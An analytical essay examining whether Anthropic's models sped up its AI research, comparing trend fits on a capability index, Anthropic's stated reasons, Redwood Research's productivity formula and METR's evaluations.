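| Model | Card | AECI | Anthropic's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 155.5 | Below Mythos Preview, which scored 158.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 162.1 | Above the old trend, but no further change in slope |
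| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 162.0 | Above the old trend by a margin similar to other recent Mythos models |

The scores come from different editions of the index. The score for Opus 4.8 is also based on only 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches.

The fit includes only models that set records, so Opus 4.7 and 4.8 didn't change the slope ratio, even though both lay on the old trend. Oddly, the fit also leaves out Opus 5, which Anthropic reported had the highest score it had measured, 0.8 points above Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic excluded it because the two were statistically indistinguishable. In the September card, Anthropic called Opus 5 its previous frontier.

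By the time it wrote the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had enough models to judge whether the trend had jumped once or become steeper. It concluded that Mythos Preview had caused a one-time upward shift in the whole trend, and that the pace since then matched the earlier long-term trend.

A rough calculation supports this. If we start from Mythos Preview's 158.3 points in April and extend each slope to September 1, the old rate of 13.6 points a year gives a score of 163.8. The slope of 28.8 gives 169.9, and the steepest gives 185.4. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with an interval from 158.2 to 169.0. Changes between editions could move these comparisons by about 2 points, since the score for Mythos 5 fell from 161.3 to 159.5 between July and September. The steepest line would still be far outside the interval, but the slope of 28.8 is harder to exclude, especially if the interval is too narrow.

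Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, put the model's ability to do AI research at or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic again reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI.

All of these readings cover only released models, unlike METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up. METR's assessment, linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026), is dated November 5, four days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2.

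The jump at Mythos Preview probably accounts for part of METR's estimate. If progress across a year of evenly spaced models stays at the old rate except for a single 5.8-point jump halfway through, a joined fit gives a slope ratio of about 1.5. That is within METR's range, but a ratio of 1.9 would require further gains among the newest models. Anthropic's September analysis couldn't have included models that finished training afterward.

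The two estimates led to a dispute over the safety threshold. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 didn't reach it, and Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He argued that Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out a doubling, because METR's estimate allowed for a speed-up of up to threefold. That estimate was for an unreleased model that Mowshowitz considered reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability.

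That is a good reason not to be confident about the pace. It doesn't establish the cause, because a slope ratio reflects every source of progress, including people's new ideas and larger training runs.

### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upward at Mythos Preview but gave four reasons for not attributing a doubling to AI.

The first was that human researchers made the advances behind the model. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had received no significant help from the weaker models available at the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the advances were secret, though external reviewers received more detail. Researchers may also overlook indirect help, for example if a model fixed the software that ran their experiments.

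Anthropic's second argument was that any AI assistance that contributed to Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so the bend couldn't show what Mythos Preview itself would do for research. Anyone can check this reasoning, and it is correct, but the policy's test is whether AI is accelerating progress, regardless of which model is responsible. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* adds that if weaker models had caused a large acceleration, we should expect a stronger model to cause a larger one.

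The third reason came from a staff survey. Technical employees estimated how productive Mythos Preview made them compared with working without AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about four times. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress less than twofold, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Anthropic didn't publish the calculation, so outsiders can only partly check this reasoning.

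Finally, Anthropic followed up on several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic gave no examples that outsiders could examine. It noted that it had investigated only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions nobody had noticed.

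### From productivity to progress

Redwood Research offers a way to check the third reason. It interprets a fourfold productivity gain as a situation in which the company would be equally well off if all its technical staff worked four times as fast without AI. Its formula for the resulting speed of AI research is

research speed = Lᵃ × E^(1 − a),

where L is the speed-up in labor, E is the increase in computing power for experiments, and a is the weight of labor. Redwood Research uses a weight of 0.55. With no extra computing power, a fourfold speed-up in labor then makes research about 2.15 times as fast.

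Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Faster research affects only the first part, so

overall speed-up = ⅔ × research speed + ⅓.

This gives a speed-up of about 1.75, close to but below Anthropic's threshold of 2. Redwood Research considers weights from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and different weights in that range lead to very different conclusions.

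| Weight of labor | Overall speed-up at 4× productivity | Productivity gain needed for a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 1.8× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 2.1× | 3.7× |

Anthropic estimated that a doubling would require a productivity gain of about 40×, roughly ten times the gain it observed. In this formula, that implies a weight of about 0.25, just below the plausible range. Redwood Research was therefore skeptical and asked Anthropic to publish its model or let a third party review it privately.

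The survey may also have exaggerated the gain. Anthropic later described it as an informal, opt-in poll on Slack with 130 responses. METR told Anthropic that it suspected the answers were too high. Redwood Research guessed that the real figure was about 1.55×, which by its formula would speed up progress by only 18%. So Anthropic's conclusion that progress hadn't doubled is probably right for Mythos Preview, even if its stated safety margin is too large.

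A bend alone isn't enough to identify its cause. Under the same formula, a company that suddenly had four times as much computing power for experiments, with no help from AI, would progress 1.6 times as fast overall. A larger training run could also raise the next model's score without any change in research speed. Anthropic doesn't publish enough about its use of compute for outsiders to separate these effects from those of AI assistance.

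### A straight trend isn't proof either

AI could also be contributing a lot to its own development without producing a break. Anthropic believed in September that its use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining its pace of progress. If ideas get harder to find, growth might have fallen from 14 points a year to 7 without AI assistance. AI would then have made growth twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, even though the trend stayed straight.

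Anthropic's slope ratio compares the current pace of progress with the past pace. An estimate of AI's effect would instead compare the current pace with the pace the company would have achieved without AI. The two give the same answer only if progress without AI would have continued at the old rate.

### Telling feedback from a jump

More data could at least separate a one-off advance from growing feedback between AI models and AI research. Suppose that each point on the index makes further progress faster by a fraction f of the original pace. Then

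growth in points a year = b × [1 + f × (C − C₀)],

where C is the current score and C₀ the score at the start. Under this assumption, growth itself rises exponentially. With a starting rate b of 13.6 points a year, the result depends greatly on the strength of the feedback.

| Extra speed per index point | Pace after 1 year | Points above the straight trend | Pace after 2 years | Points above the straight trend |
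|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.15× | 1 | 1.3× | 4 |
| 5% | 2.0× | 6 | 3.9× | 31 |

After one year, strong feedback puts the score about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview's jump did. After two years, strong feedback puts the score far above where a one-off jump would leave it, which is still only 6 points above the trend. Weak feedback would be hard to detect even after two years. A steady increase in the growth rate of compute could produce a similar curve, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI assistance.

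### Evidence from inside the company

Measures of research work could help fill the gap. Anthropic found no sudden change in its internal measures when it introduced Opus 5, and its staff adopted the model less than it would expect after a large improvement. Most of the acceleration it observed was in engineering work rather than research judgment. But it publishes few of these measures, for competitive reasons. Anthropic also warned that its indicators lag, so it would struggle to detect a very recent acceleration.

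Anthropic has described a measure called CoBench, which gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date. The model must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic expects a model able to replace its research staff to score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on CoBench but slightly higher on AECI. The two measures can therefore give conflicting results about small improvements, even at the same company.

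METR's external tests of Mythos 5.1 showed a similar division between kinds of work. The model did particularly well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, a task with clear and frequent feedback. It was below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but was still likely to speed up researchers noticeably. METR based this conclusion mainly on information from Anthropic and didn't assess how the company calculates its rate of progress.

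A controlled experiment would provide better causal evidence. A company could give a new model to randomly selected teams first and compare how quickly all the teams complete similar projects. An increase in company-wide compute could not easily explain a difference between the groups. The experiment would miss benefits that spread to the other teams, such as better shared software, and a project finished twice as fast might not improve the next model by twice as much. Even so, the experiment would measure the effect of AI assistance directly instead of inferring it from a few benchmark scores.

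When an experiment isn't possible, better surveys would help. Redwood Research recommends publishing the exact questions and how long people spent on them, and interviewing employees who understand the difference between faster work on individual tasks and faster progress overall. Ideally, a third party would conduct the interviews. Naam found that real tasks at OpenAI grew more slowly than benchmark trends predicted, which is another reason to measure actual work.

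Comparing companies would help show whether a break occurred across the whole field. In data from Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5, scored only 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released about seven weeks earlier. Anthropic's trend could therefore bend sharply while the public frontier hardly changed. If several companies sped up soon after adopting better AI assistants, and their compute growth didn't change, AI assistance would be a more convincing explanation.
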